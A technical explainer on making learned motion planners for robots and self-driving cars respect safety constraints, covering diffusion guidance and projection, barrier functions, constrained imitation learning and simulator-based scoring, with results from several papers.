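Many newer trajectory models are diffusion models. They remove noise from a random starting trajectory in a series of steps, often between 10 and 100, and each step is an opportunity to correct it. Early steps settle the overall route and later ones the details. Let $\tau^k$ be the whole trajectory with $k$ steps to go, so that $\tau^0$ is the finished plan. An ordinary step is

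$$\tau^{k-1}=\mu_\theta(\tau^k,k)+\sigma_k\,\varepsilon$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is the network's less noisy estimate, $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\sigma_k$ sets its size.

Suppose a waypoint must stay at least 2 metres from the centre of a post, but the network's estimate puts it 1.5 metres away. Let $h=d^2-2^2$, where $d$ is the distance to the centre, so the constraint holds when $h\ge 0$. Here $h=-1.75$. The numbers below omit the random noise.

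**Gradient guidance** shifts the estimate in the direction that increases $h$:

$$\tau^{k-1}=\mu_\theta+w\,\nabla h(\mu_\theta)+\sigma_k\,\varepsilon$$

At 1.5 metres from the post, the gradient has length 3 and points away from the post. With a weight $w$ of 0.1, the waypoint moves 0.3 metres, to 1.8 metres. It still violates the constraint, and the noise or the network's next step may move it back towards the post.

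**Projection** applies $\Pi_C$ to the result of the ordinary step, which puts the waypoint at exactly 2 metres. If the last step includes a successful projection, the finished trajectory satisfies the constraint.

**A control barrier function** limits how fast a safety margin may shrink. In its original use, $h$ is a function of the machine's state. It is a control barrier function if, for every state $s$ with $h(s)\ge 0$, some available action $u$ satisfies

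$$h\big(f(s,u)\big)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(s),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1$$

where $f(s,u)$ is the next state. With $\alpha=0.2$, a margin of 10 may fall to 8 and then to 6.4, but never below zero. The states with $h\ge 0$ therefore form a controlled invariant set. Engineers often use this inequality as a run-time filter on an existing policy.

The condition that a suitable action exists is essential. In the earlier braking example, the margin $x-v^2/10$ is a control barrier function because full braking keeps it constant. The distance $x$ to the obstacle does not qualify, because it can still be positive when a crash is already unavoidable.

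Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, apply the inequality to the denoising steps. The initial random trajectory almost always violates the constraint, so they add an allowance $e_k$ that covers the initial violation and shrinks to zero by the last step. Each step must satisfy

$$h(\tau^{k-1})+e_{k-1}\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\big(h(\tau^k)+e_k\big)$$

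and the method applies the smallest correction that achieves this. Suppose the waypoint was already at 1.5 metres before the step, the allowance falls from 2.0 to 1.6, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The right side is then 0.225, so $h$ must be at least −1.375, and the waypoint has to move out to 1.62 metres. Later steps move it the rest of the way.

### Guarantees and better odds

Guidance makes violations rarer but does not rule them out, even when the gradient comes from a barrier function. In *Safer Trajectory Planning with CBF-guided Diffusion Model for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) turned the barrier inequality into a probability of being safe and steered simulated drones to increase that probability. Collisions fell by 94.7%, so about one in 19 remained.

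Gadginmath and colleagues prove that the finished sample satisfies the constraint if their inequality holds exactly at every step. Their algorithm instead enforces a linear approximation of the inequality, which is faster to solve, and they do not bound the total error this causes. For the distance to a post, the approximation underestimates $h$, which is safe, but for a limit on jerky movement it overestimates $h$, so a step can pass the approximate test and slightly fail the exact one. Evaluating $h$ on the finished trajectory would detect any resulting violation.

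In the experiments, no finished sample broke the constraint. One experiment used an existing diffusion policy for a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block into place, and limited how sharply the planned motion could change. Over 100 episodes, the original policy exceeded the limit an average of 14 times per episode, and the constrained policy never did. Both had a mean reward of 0.92. Computing time rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds per plan, which is fast enough for a robot that acts ten times a second. The constraint applied only to the commanded positions. To avoid collisions, the method would need a model of how those commands move the robot and the block.

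*Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues, 2025) compares projection with two methods that use a variable penalty. These work like guidance, but the weight on the constraint rises during denoising while the trajectory violates it. One of them, the augmented Lagrangian method, also penalises the square of the violation. Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalty methods converge to a locally optimal solution as the number of denoising steps goes to infinity. A real planner runs a limited number of steps, so small violations can remain.

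The tests used two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the snake-like Swimmer, with a limit on how fast one joint could turn. The constraint was a barrier inequality between consecutive planned states. A second learned model converted these states into actions.

| Robot and method | Violations in the plan | Violations when executed | Reward | Seconds per denoising step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
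| Hopper, unconstrained | 2.55 | 2.61 | 3,592 | 0.003 |
| Hopper, projection | 0.00 | 0.29 | 3,547 | 0.93 |
| Hopper, augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.38 | 3,553 | 0.003 |
| Swimmer, unconstrained | 8.38 | 1.12 | 57 | 0.003 |
| Swimmer, projection | 0.00 | 0.61 | 59 | 0.90 |
| Swimmer, augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.00 | 89 | 0.003 |

Projection removed every violation from the plans but not from the robots' movements, because it constrains only the planned states and nothing ensures that the robot reaches them. Projection also tends to put trajectories on the boundary of the constraint, as Zhang and colleagues show in a small example, so a slight tracking error can push the robot across it. This may be why the penalty method did better on Swimmer despite its slightly worse plans.

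The difference was larger in a task where a ball had to avoid a moving obstacle and the planner knew only the obstacle's current state. The violation rate was 38% without constraints, 26% with projection and 2% with the augmented Lagrangian method.

Projection was also slow on the two robots. It took 0.93 seconds per denoising step, so a plan requiring 20 denoising steps would take about 19 seconds. Projection was much faster with simpler constraints. In a small maze with fixed obstacles, it took 0.011 seconds per step and again removed every violation. The augmented Lagrangian method took 0.002 seconds per step and left a total violation of 0.002, compared with 7.3 for the unconstrained planner.

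*D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) combines guidance with projection. Barrier gradients push the trajectory away from obstacles, and a second gradient pulls it towards the goal. In the last 10 of 20 denoising steps, an optimiser projects the trajectory onto the set of trajectories that obey the robot's equations of motion and keep clear of obstacles. The optimiser is a form of model predictive control, which plans over a short horizon and replans after each action. The guidance is meant to give the optimiser a starting point from which it can find a feasible solution.

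The table gives the share of runs in which a simulated robot arm reached its goal without breaking any constraint. The diffusion model had learned from demonstrations without obstacles.

| Planner | Fixed obstacles | Moving, scene 1 | Moving, scene 2 | Moving, scene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser (no safety method) | 5% | 20% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| CoBL (guidance only) | 5% | 10% | 77.5% | 80% |
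| DPCC-C (projection only) | 90% | 75% | 45% | 42.5% |
| D-SafeMPC (both) | 80% | 100% | 87.5% | 92.5% |

With fixed obstacles, the planner that used only guidance reached the goal every time but broke a constraint in 95% of runs. Projection alone did well with fixed obstacles but much worse with moving ones. Other versions of the projection-only planner did better with moving obstacles, reaching up to 80%, 60% and 75%, but none matched the combination of guidance and projection. Sayar and colleagues used ten random seeds per planner, so the gap between 80% and 90% means little. They report that their planner needed less computing time per decision than the others that used this kind of optimiser, but planners without projection were much faster.

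The combined method guarantees a safe plan only if the optimiser finds a feasible solution within its time limit. Even then, the guarantee covers only the planning horizon, because the optimiser enforces $h\ge 0$ at each planned step but does not require the last state to lie in the safe set. The guarantee also assumes that the obstacles' future movements are known in advance.

### What a strong correction does to realism

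A correction can satisfy the constraint and still produce a movement that no driver would make. If a path has ten waypoints a second, moving one of them 10 centimetres sideways while its neighbours stay in place adds $2\times 0.1/0.1^2=20$ m/s² of lateral acceleration at that point. This is more than twice what the tyres can supply on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8. Diehl and colleagues instead correct the controls and recompute the path, which spreads the change over the waypoints that follow.

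Diffusion models can also repair some of the damage themselves. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) guided a driving planner towards a target speed. At each step they estimated the finished trajectory, adjusted it to bring the speed closer to the target, added noise again and continued denoising. In their example the adjustment made the path shorter, as intended, but "more jittery", and the next round of denoising smoothed it. They had not yet tested the method on avoiding collisions.

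This repair works only if enough denoising steps remain after the correction. Gadginmath and colleagues derive a bound on how far their corrections can shift the distribution of samples:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{safe}}\,\|\,p)\ \le\ \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k\frac{\|u_k\|^2}{g_k^2}\,\Delta\Big]$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the corrected distribution $p_{\text{safe}}$ differs from the original $p$. On the right, $u_k$ is the correction at step $k$, $g_k$ is the noise level and $\Delta$ is the step size. A correction of the same size adds a quarter as much to the divergence when the noise is twice as strong, so it is better to correct early, when the noise is stronger. The method's shrinking allowance is designed to make corrections early.

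They measured the effect on images of bedrooms. When they required the lower third of a picture to be dark, projection at every step produced a black band across the scene, while their method produced dark furniture. When they forced the same window into every picture, the variety of the rest of the image fell by about 10%, which they attribute to the window suiting only some rooms. It is unclear how far these results apply to trajectories.

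Zhang and colleagues measured how far each corrected trajectory was from the one the model would have produced without constraints. In the small maze, this distance was about 10 for projection and for both penalty methods, but 43 for SafeDiffuser, an earlier method based on barrier functions. All of them removed nearly all violations, so SafeDiffuser changed the trajectories far more than necessary. In a larger maze, the distances were all between 188 and 200. On Hopper, the constraint reduced the reward by only about 1%.

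Pal and colleagues measured realism more directly. They used a simpler form of guidance to make simulated cars cut in and brake suddenly, then compared the cars' speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) with those of normal driving. The deviation was 0.36 to 0.38 (lower is more realistic), similar to an earlier method's. They give no value for the same cars without guidance, so the effect of the guidance on realism is unknown.

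A plan can be far from the recordings and still be realistic. More than a quarter of the recorded trajectories that Baden and colleagues examined were physically impossible, so a correction that moves a plan away from those makes it more realistic.

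## Putting the constraint into imitation training

A correction to the model's output has to run every time the model plans. Engineers can instead train the network to produce safe plans by itself, by changing the examples it copies, the loss it minimises or the order of the training steps. The methods below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

### Correcting the demonstrations

The simplest method is to delete the demonstrations that break the constraint. On the road where every driver drove at 22 m/s and the safe limit was 20 m/s, this would leave no data. Deletion can also remove the most useful recordings. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) gives the example of a driver who brakes sharply for a pedestrian. The recording breaks a limit on acceleration, but it is one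 of the few that show how to handle an emergency.

It is usually better to keep the state and replace the expert's action with the nearest safe one. The network then has only safe actions to copy, but it never copies them perfectly. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) points out that nothing in the fitting keeps these errors on the safe side of the constraint, and the replacement actions leave no margin for them.

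### Adding mistakes to the data

Even safe demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake, because good drivers seldom make one. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) worked on this problem in *ChauffeurNet* at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. Their network took a top-down drawing of the road, traffic and route, and predicted ten positions for the car over the next two seconds. They trained it on about 26 million examples, or 60 days of driving. With imitation alone, the simulated car got stuck behind parked vehicles or hit them.

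The recorded driving lacked mistakes, so ChauffeurNet added synthetic ones. It moved the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car there by up to 60°, and fitted a smooth curve through the start, the moved point and the end. The second half of the curve shows a recovery that no driver had performed.

Some of these curves hit a kerb or another vehicle. Bansal and colleagues kept them and added losses that penalise such overlaps. The collision loss is

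$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y}B(x,y)\,O(x,y)$$

where $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the drawing in pixels, $B(x,y)$ is the predicted probability that the car covers a pixel, and $O(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user covers it and 0 otherwise. A similar loss penalises leaving the road. Without the made-up mistakes, these losses would soon have stopped having any effect. No recorded drive contains a collision, so a network that imitates the recordings well has almost no overlap to penalise.

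The imitation loss rewards copying the altered examples even when they end in a collision. Bansal and colleagues therefore gave them a tenth of the weight of real examples. They also switched off the imitation losses for a random half of all examples, so the model learned from that half through the other losses alone.

In 20 simulated approaches to a parked car, the full model collided in 10%, while plain imitation and the partial versions collided in about half. In 20 starts away from the lane centre before a bend, plain imitation never recovered, the version with only altered paths added recovered in half, and the full model always recovered. The full model did worse than one partial version behind a slow car, where it twice tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road. On recorded drives, its predictions were further from the human path than those of plain imitation, so plain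 imitation would have scored better in an open-loop test even though it drove worse in simulation.

Waymo used the network to drive a minivan on a private test track but did not replace its main planner with it. That planner combined machine learning with explicit reasoning, according to Waymo's *Learning to Drive*.

*Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) describes a newer method that creates the mistakes while the expert is driving. At each step, it simulates hundreds of action sequences to find the safest way to move, then pushes the robot the opposite way. The dataset records the expert's intended action without the push, so it includes many recoveries from dangerous positions. A simulated four-legged robot trained on 80 such demonstrations collided in about 25% of runs, which is still far from safe but better than plain cloning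 with the same number of demonstrations.

### DAgger and the learner's own states

Made-up mistakes are guesses about where the network will go wrong. DAgger instead lets the network act, which shows where it actually goes wrong, and then asks the expert to label the states it reached. In early rounds, the expert can do some of the driving, because a poor policy reaches many states that a better one never will.

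Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game whose track floats in space. A human supplied the steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After 15 rounds the policy never fell off the track. Plain cloning did not improve with extra laps from the human, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries.

The constraint enters DAgger only through the expert's labels, so if the expert violates it, the model is trained to violate it too. The expert also has to label thousands of states that the learned policy reaches, so in driving the expert is usually a program with access to the map and the exact positions of other vehicles.

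In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined DAgger with altered paths and a clearance penalty, and measured what each contributed. They adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, in photorealistic simulations with log replay. A program with access to the map supplied paths back to the route from the states the model reached. The score was zero if the model had an at-fault collision, left the road or strayed 4 metres from the route. Otherwise it depended on progress, up to a maximum of 1.

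Over 433 test scenes, the original model scored 0.377. Training on human recordings and altered paths raised this to 0.766, and the full method reached 0.907. Removing the DAgger examples from the final training lowered the score by 0.117, and removing the altered paths lowered it by 0.063. Switching off the clearance penalty on states without a target path lowered it by only 0.007, which is within the noise. In an earlier version without the map program, however, adding such states with the penalty had raised the score by 0.111. The penalty therefore seems to work mainly as a substitute for expert labels.

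The clearance penalty was allowed to bend the path but not shorten it, because the network could otherwise have reduced the penalty by slowing down. Training therefore improved the steering but did not change the braking. About 15 scenes ended in an at-fault collision with something in front, both before and after the closed-loop training. The number rose to 76 when the researchers removed a run-time rule that limits speed behind another vehicle.

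### Why a weighted penalty leaves a violation

When the designer can compute the distance to the safe set, the loss can include it directly. Let $v$ be the network's output, $\bar u$ the demonstrated action and $\Pi_C(v)$ the nearest safe action. The combined loss is

$$\tfrac12\|v-\bar u\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|v-\Pi_C(v)\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the constraint. At the minimum, the two gradients cancel:

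$$(v-\bar u)+\lambda\big(v-\Pi_C(v)\big)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad \|v-\Pi_C(v)\|=\frac{\|v-\bar u\|}{\lambda}$$

The remaining violation equals the size of the imitation gradient divided by the penalty weight. Cao and Borrelli prove that the same holds for other smooth imitation losses. If the demonstration is unsafe, no finite weight removes the violation, because the penalty's gradient is zero at the boundary of the safe set and cannot offset the nonzero imitation gradient.

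For the drivers who did 22 m/s where the limit should be 20, the minimum is at $v=(22+20\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which is 21 m/s for a weight of 1, 20.18 for a weight of 10 and 20.02 for a weight of 100. A designer can compensate by setting a lower target limit. With a weight of 10, a target of 19.8 gives exactly 20, but finding that margin requires knowing how strongly the demonstrations pull the speed upward. A penalty proportional to the distance, rather than its square, has a nonzero slope just past the boundary, so in this example it gives exactly 20 for any weight of 2 or more. However, the slope changes abruptly at the boundary, which makes gradient descent jump back and forth across it.

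A large weight also slows learning. In this example, gradient descent is stable only if the step size is below $2/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.18 for a weight of 10 and 0.02 for a weight of 100. Reducing the step size shrinks the updates towards the demonstrations in proportion.

These small violations may matter less than errors about which states are safe. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* used a weighted penalty when neither the car's dynamics nor the safe set was known, and learned both from DAgger's runs. All states on a successful run must be safe, but a failed run usually starts with safe states too, so the method drops a state from the unsafe examples if it lies among nearby states from successful runs. With camera images as input, the policy drove 50 laps in a row within about 80 training epochs, while plain DAgger never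 got past 10 laps. The policy was slower than the expert, averaging 5.67 seconds per lap against 4.81. Results varied so much that the paper recommends stopping training at the performance peak.

### Adjusting the weight

Dual ascent sets the weight automatically by treating it as a Lagrange multiplier, raising it while the constraint is violated and lowering it when the constraint is met with a margin. In the speed example, with a penalty of $\lambda(v-20)$, the weight settles at 2, where the gradient of the penalty cancels the gradient of the imitation loss at $v = 20$.

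If two constraints contradict each other, no weights can satisfy both. Andrews and colleagues study this case with a car that must keep its acceleration under a cap and also stop before a pedestrian. At 10 m/s with a pedestrian 8 metres away, the car must brake at 6.25 m/s² or more, which a cap of 5 m/s² would forbid.

One way to train an imitation network under two constraints is to rank them, here putting pedestrian safety above a cap on acceleration. The method uses an augmented Lagrangian in which the squared penalty on the acceleration cap fades while the pedestrian penalty stays constant. Training then provably satisfies the pedestrian constraint first, keeps the excess acceleration as small as possible second, and imitates the expert as closely as those two priorities allow. The proof assumes a convex problem, and training a neural network is not convex, but results from a small simulation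 were consistent with it. The expert hit the pedestrian in 18% of runs. A network trained with only the acceleration cap did so in 31%, one that treated both constraints equally in 14%, and one that ranked them in none.

This ranking makes sense if the cap is there for comfort. If the cap represents tyre grip, a real car cannot exceed it, and the planned stop will fail. The simulation used the kinematic bicycle model, which leaves out tyre slip.

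### Alternating imitation and projection

Cao and Borrelli keep the two aims in separate steps instead of adding them into one loss. Each iteration $t$ of their method, interleaved projected gradient descent, works as follows:

1. Take one gradient step on the imitation loss.
2. Compute the network's action in each training state, and project it onto the set of safe actions.
3. Take a gradient step that moves the network's actions towards these projected ones.
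4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $K_t=\lceil c\log(t+2)\rceil$ safety steps.

The constant $c$ sets the number of safety steps, which grows slowly during training. A version that needs less computation calculates the projected actions once per iteration and holds them fixed.

In the speed example, suppose the output is at the 20 m/s limit and an imitation step with a step size of 0.1 raises it to 20.2 m/s. If each safety step halves the excess, three steps reduce it to 0.025 m/s and eight reduce it to less than 0.001 m/s. The violation shrinks exponentially with the number of safety steps, without any change to the imitation step size.

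A network cannot move each action separately, because all of them depend on the same weights. Cao and Borrelli measure how far the actual changes stray from the intended ones, with $\kappa$ for the imitation steps and $\kappa_S$ for the safety steps. Zero means that the change goes exactly where it should. For a fixed dataset and convex sets of safe actions, they prove that violations on the training states go to zero if $\kappa_S$ stays below 1 and the number of safety steps keeps growing. If also $\kappa+\kappa_S<1$, the final distance from the best safe actions is at most

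$$\frac{\kappa+\kappa_S}{1-\kappa-\kappa_S}\,d_\star$$

where $d_\star$ is the distance between the demonstrations and the safe set.

The first test used a simple moving mass, for which the best safe plan could be computed. The network output 20 future actions at a time, and plans that ignored the constraint were unsafe in about 70% of the training states. After 4,000 gradient steps, training with a penalty left violations in 49% of runs when the penalty weight was 10 and in 1% when it was 1,000. Alternating left violations in 0–1% of runs after 1,200 to 3,800 steps.

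### The racing experiment

The main test used a simulated small car on an L-shaped track. The expert was a model predictive controller that drove close to the limit and often left the track. DAgger collected the expert's answers over 300 epochs and kept up to 40,000 examples. The expert's share of the driving fell by 1% per epoch. The network had three hidden layers of 128 units and received the car's exact state.

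A predictive safety filter supplied the projected actions. It tried 57 actions around the one proposed by the network, and simulated each one followed by a backup controller that brakes and steers to the centre line. An action counted as safe if the car stayed on the track for 15 steps with 2 centimetres to spare. The filter returned the safe action nearest to the network's. The interleaved method used between one and eight safety steps per imitation step.

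For the final test, the networks drove without the filter from 120 starting positions per training run, for up to 12 laps. An episode counted as a violation if the car went more than 0.55 metres from the centre line or turned more than 90° away from the track's direction.

| Driver or training method | Episodes with a violation | Share | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31 of 120 | 25.8% | 5.171 |
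| Expert with run-time filter | 0 of 120 | 0% | 5.219 |
| Plain cloning | 55 of 360 | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Cloning the filtered expert | 24 of 360 | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 (its best) | 21 of 360 | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 149 of 720 | 20.7% | 5.209 |
| Penalty, weight 10, equal number of safety steps | 41 of 720 | 5.7% | 5.192 |
| Dual ascent, final weight about 19 | 46 of 360 | 12.8% | 5.178 |
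| Interleaved, weight 10, fixed projections | 44 of 720 | 6.1% | 5.142 |
| Interleaved, weight 10 | 7 of 720 | 1.0% | 5.139 |

Correcting the expert's actions cut violations by more than half compared with plain cloning, but made the laps slower. The interleaved method had far fewer violations and was as fast as plain cloning. The lap times include only laps completed before the first violation, which makes the reckless policies look better than they are.

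A weight of 10 works well for the interleaved method, where the weight sets the size of the safety steps, but not for the penalty. With each method at a good weight, the violation rate was 5.8% for the penalty and 1.0% for the interleaved method. The interleaved method still needs a large enough weight. At weights of 1 or less, it violated the constraint in 137 of 1,080 episodes (12.7%), a higher rate than the penalty at its best. At a weight of 100, it did so in 6 of 360 (1.7%).

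The comparison is not entirely even, because the interleaved method takes more safety steps, and therefore more computation, and the two methods used different optimisers for the safety loss. Giving the penalty the same number of steps reduced its violations from 149 to 41 of 720, but Cao and Borrelli report this only for a weight of 10. At a weight of 0.1, the gap between the two methods might have been smaller. When the penalty's step size was reduced, as the stability condition requires, the network failed to learn to drive and violated the constraint in 271 of 360 episodes.

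### Where the gain came from

The proof does not explain the racing result, because its conditions did not hold. The data changed as DAgger added to it, the set of safe actions was not convex, and the filter found only approximate projections. Also, only 6–7.5% of the states used for the safety steps needed a correction. Because the same weights determine the action in every state, correcting those few also changed actions in other states, and 88–95% of the squared change fell on states that were already safe. $\kappa_S$ was therefore at least about 0.94, so the change was about 70° or more from the intended direction. The method stalled in a version of the moving-mass problem where only 1.5% of the states needed correcting.

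Cao and Borrelli found that the gain from interleaving safety steps came through the training data. They used plain cloning to train new networks on the final DAgger dataset from each interleaved run, with the number of safety steps held at seven. These networks violated the constraint in 13 of 360 episodes, close to the 9 of 360 for the interleaved networks. New networks trained on data from plain cloning runs violated it in 110 of 360.

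The safety steps were largest early in training, before most of the dataset had been collected. They changed where the car drove, and the expert's answers there were safer to copy. The researchers did not repeat the test with data from the penalty runs, so it is unclear whether those runs did worse because they collected worse data. A fixed set of human recordings does not change with where the car drives, so the racing experiment gives no reason to expect the same gain from one.

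### Making imitation the constraint

All of these penalties and projections need someone to define what is safe. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, use a Lagrangian method that does not. They maximise a reward for the task and treat closeness to the expert as the constraint:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)+\mathcal{H}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi_E,\pi)\le\delta$$

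Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\mathcal{H}$ rewards some randomness in the actions, and $D$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ is from the expert $\pi_E$. The Lagrange multiplier rises while the policy is further than $\delta$ from the expert. The objective does not penalize safety violations, so the policy learns to avoid forbidden places only because the expert did.

The test used a simulated board that the policy tilts to roll a marble into a hole, with 40 demonstrations and a million steps of practice. On a board with one forbidden line and one forbidden circle, the new method averaged 0.09 violations per game. Reinforcement learning without constraints averaged 1.99, and a method that first infers the constraint from the demonstrations averaged 1.54 with eight times as much practice. On a board with nine constraints, the new method averaged 1.71 violations per game, although the 40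 demonstrations contained only two violations in total.

The method suits tasks where the experts are careful and nobody can write down what they avoid. It would be a poor choice for the race car, whose expert left the track in a quarter of its episodes. Cao and Borrelli could improve on that expert because their filter defined safety independently of the demonstrations.

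## Scoring and fine-tuning imitated trajectories in a simulator

A simulator can show what a bad trajectory leads to, which recordings of good drivers rarely do. Engineers can simulate several candidate trajectories and have the vehicle follow the best one, train a network to predict the simulator's score for each candidate, or fine-tune the network in the simulator using rewards for good runs. Each method requires engineers to express the safety requirement as a numerical score, which usually also includes progress and comfort.

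### Simulating proposals and driving the best

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, showed how much selection can achieve without any learning. They built their planner, PDM-Closed, for nuPlan, a benchmark made from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. nuPlan starts 15-second simulations from recorded scenes and gives the planner a detailed map and the exact position of every road user. Other vehicles either follow log replay or react to the car using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for keeping a safe gap:

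$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a\left(1-\Big(\frac{v}{v_0}\Big)^{\delta}-\Big(\frac{s^*}{s}\Big)^2\right)$$

Here $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle in front, $s^*$ the safety margin and $a$ the acceleration limit. The exponent $\delta$ sets how sharply acceleration drops as the vehicle nears its target speed.

PDM-Closed uses the same formula to generate its candidates:

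1. Find the centre line of the route, and assume that every other road user keeps its present speed and direction.
2. Generate 15 proposals with the IDM, from five target speeds (20% to 100% of the speed limit) and three lines (the centre line and one metre to either side).
3. Simulate four seconds of each proposal with a controller and the kinematic bicycle model.
4. Score the simulated movements for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and select the best.
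5. Brake hard instead if even the best proposal would hit something within two seconds.

Dauner and colleagues compared it with learned planners in 1,118 scenarios. One of the learned planners, PDM-Open, was their own small network, which received only the centre line and the car's recent motion. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Closed loop, traffic reacts | Closed loop, log replay | Match with recordings |
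|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| IDM alone | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Recorded human drive | 80 | 94 | 100 |

Planners that matched the recordings better mostly drove worse. The same trade-off appeared within a single planner, the IDM. Cutting its acceleration limit from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s² raised its open-loop score, which measures how well it matches the recordings, from 38 to 48, but lowered its closed-loop score in reactive traffic from 77 to 54. One reason is that a planner loses most of its open-loop score if it picks a different lane from the human driver, even if it drives that lane perfectly.

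PDM-Hybrid adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed's trajectory, but only to waypoints more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's controller does not use. The correction doubled the score for matching the recordings and left the driving in simulation unchanged. PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which scored planners on both.

PDM-Closed had some advantages on the nuPlan benchmark. Its scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's, it simulates proposals with the same vehicle model as the test, and it doesn't have to detect pedestrians from camera images. The recorded human drives scored only 80 in reactive traffic, probably because the simulated vehicles no longer behaved like the ones the humans had responded to. Scoring higher than the human drives on this test is therefore weak evidence of better driving.

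Selection also cannot produce a manoeuvre missing from the candidates. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) describe a scene in which the car has to cross several lanes to reach its goal. They generated 15 proposals with each of four learned planners, and none included a lane change. They also gave several planners perfect knowledge of how other road users would move, but this did not improve their driving. As a remedy, they extended PDM-Closed with smooth paths into the other lanes of the route. The extended planner did much better than existing planners on a benchmark of rare, interactive scenes.

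### The NAVSIM score

*NAVSIM* applies the same kind of scoring to models that plan from camera images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, give the formula for one scene, which in the version they used comes to

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. These two multiply everything else. The other three enter a weighted average: TTC for keeping enough time to a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. (The full formula has a third multiplier for driving in the right direction, which Li and colleagues left out because of an implementation problem.)

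A plan that passes every safety and comfort check and makes 80% of the reference progress scores $(5+2+4)/12=0.92$. If the same plan came too close to the car in front, it would lose the five TTC points and score 0.50. If it left the road, it would score zero regardless of its progress.

The multiplied terms therefore work like constraints within a scene but not over a whole test, because the benchmark averages over scenes and a model can make up for a few zeros with more progress elsewhere. Human drivers score 94.8 on the standard test and lose nearly all of the other 5.2 points on progress, where they score 87.5. *DriveZero* (2026), a camera-based planner from the carmaker Xiaomi, reached 95.3 in its best version. It scored 99.2 for avoiding collisions and 99.4 for staying on the road, where the humans scored 100 on both, but 92.5 for progress. Those five extra points of progress add 2.1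 points to the total, enough to offset a zero in two scenes out of a hundred.

The score also covers only hazards that were present in the recording. On the earlier road with 40 metres of visibility, the drivers who drove at 22 m/s would get the full safety score because no obstacle appeared. A planner that slowed to the safe 20 m/s would lose points for progress.

### Predicting the score from images

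PDM-Closed simulates its proposals while driving, which requires the positions of everything around the car. Hydra-MDP runs the simulation during training instead. Li and colleagues grouped 700,000 recorded four-second trajectories into 8,192 typical ones, which form the fixed set the network chooses from. For every training scene, they simulated each trajectory in the set using the true positions of other road users and stored its result on each part of the NAVSIM score.

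The network receives only camera images, lidar data and the car's own state. It learns to predict, for every trajectory on the menu, how close it is to the human's path and how it would do on each part of the score. When driving, it picks the trajectory with the highest value of

$$w_1\log S^{\text{im}}+w_2\log S^{\text{NC}}+w_3\log S^{\text{DAC}}+w_4\log\big(5S^{\text{TTC}}+2S^{\text{C}}+5S^{\text{EP}}\big)$$

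where each $S$ is a predicted score and $S^{\text{im}}$ is the predicted closeness to human driving. No simulation runs in the car.

| What the network learned to predict | NAVSIM score | Staying on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the human path | 80.9 | 89.1 |
| The same, plus the total score | 80.2 | 88.9 |
| The same, plus separate safety and comfort scores | 83.0 | 91.7 |
| The same, with tuned weights | 85.7 | 96.1 |
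| The same, plus progress | 86.5 | 96.0 |

Predicting the total score as a single number did not help, which Li and colleagues attributed to its irregular distribution. As an alternative to learned scores, they also tried detecting objects with the network and checking the trajectories against them with a hand-written rule. With a smaller set of 4,096 trajectories, this raised the score from 79.7 to 79.9, while learned scores raised it to 82.6. Larger image networks raised the method's score to 91.0, and it won the 2024 *NAVSIM* competition.

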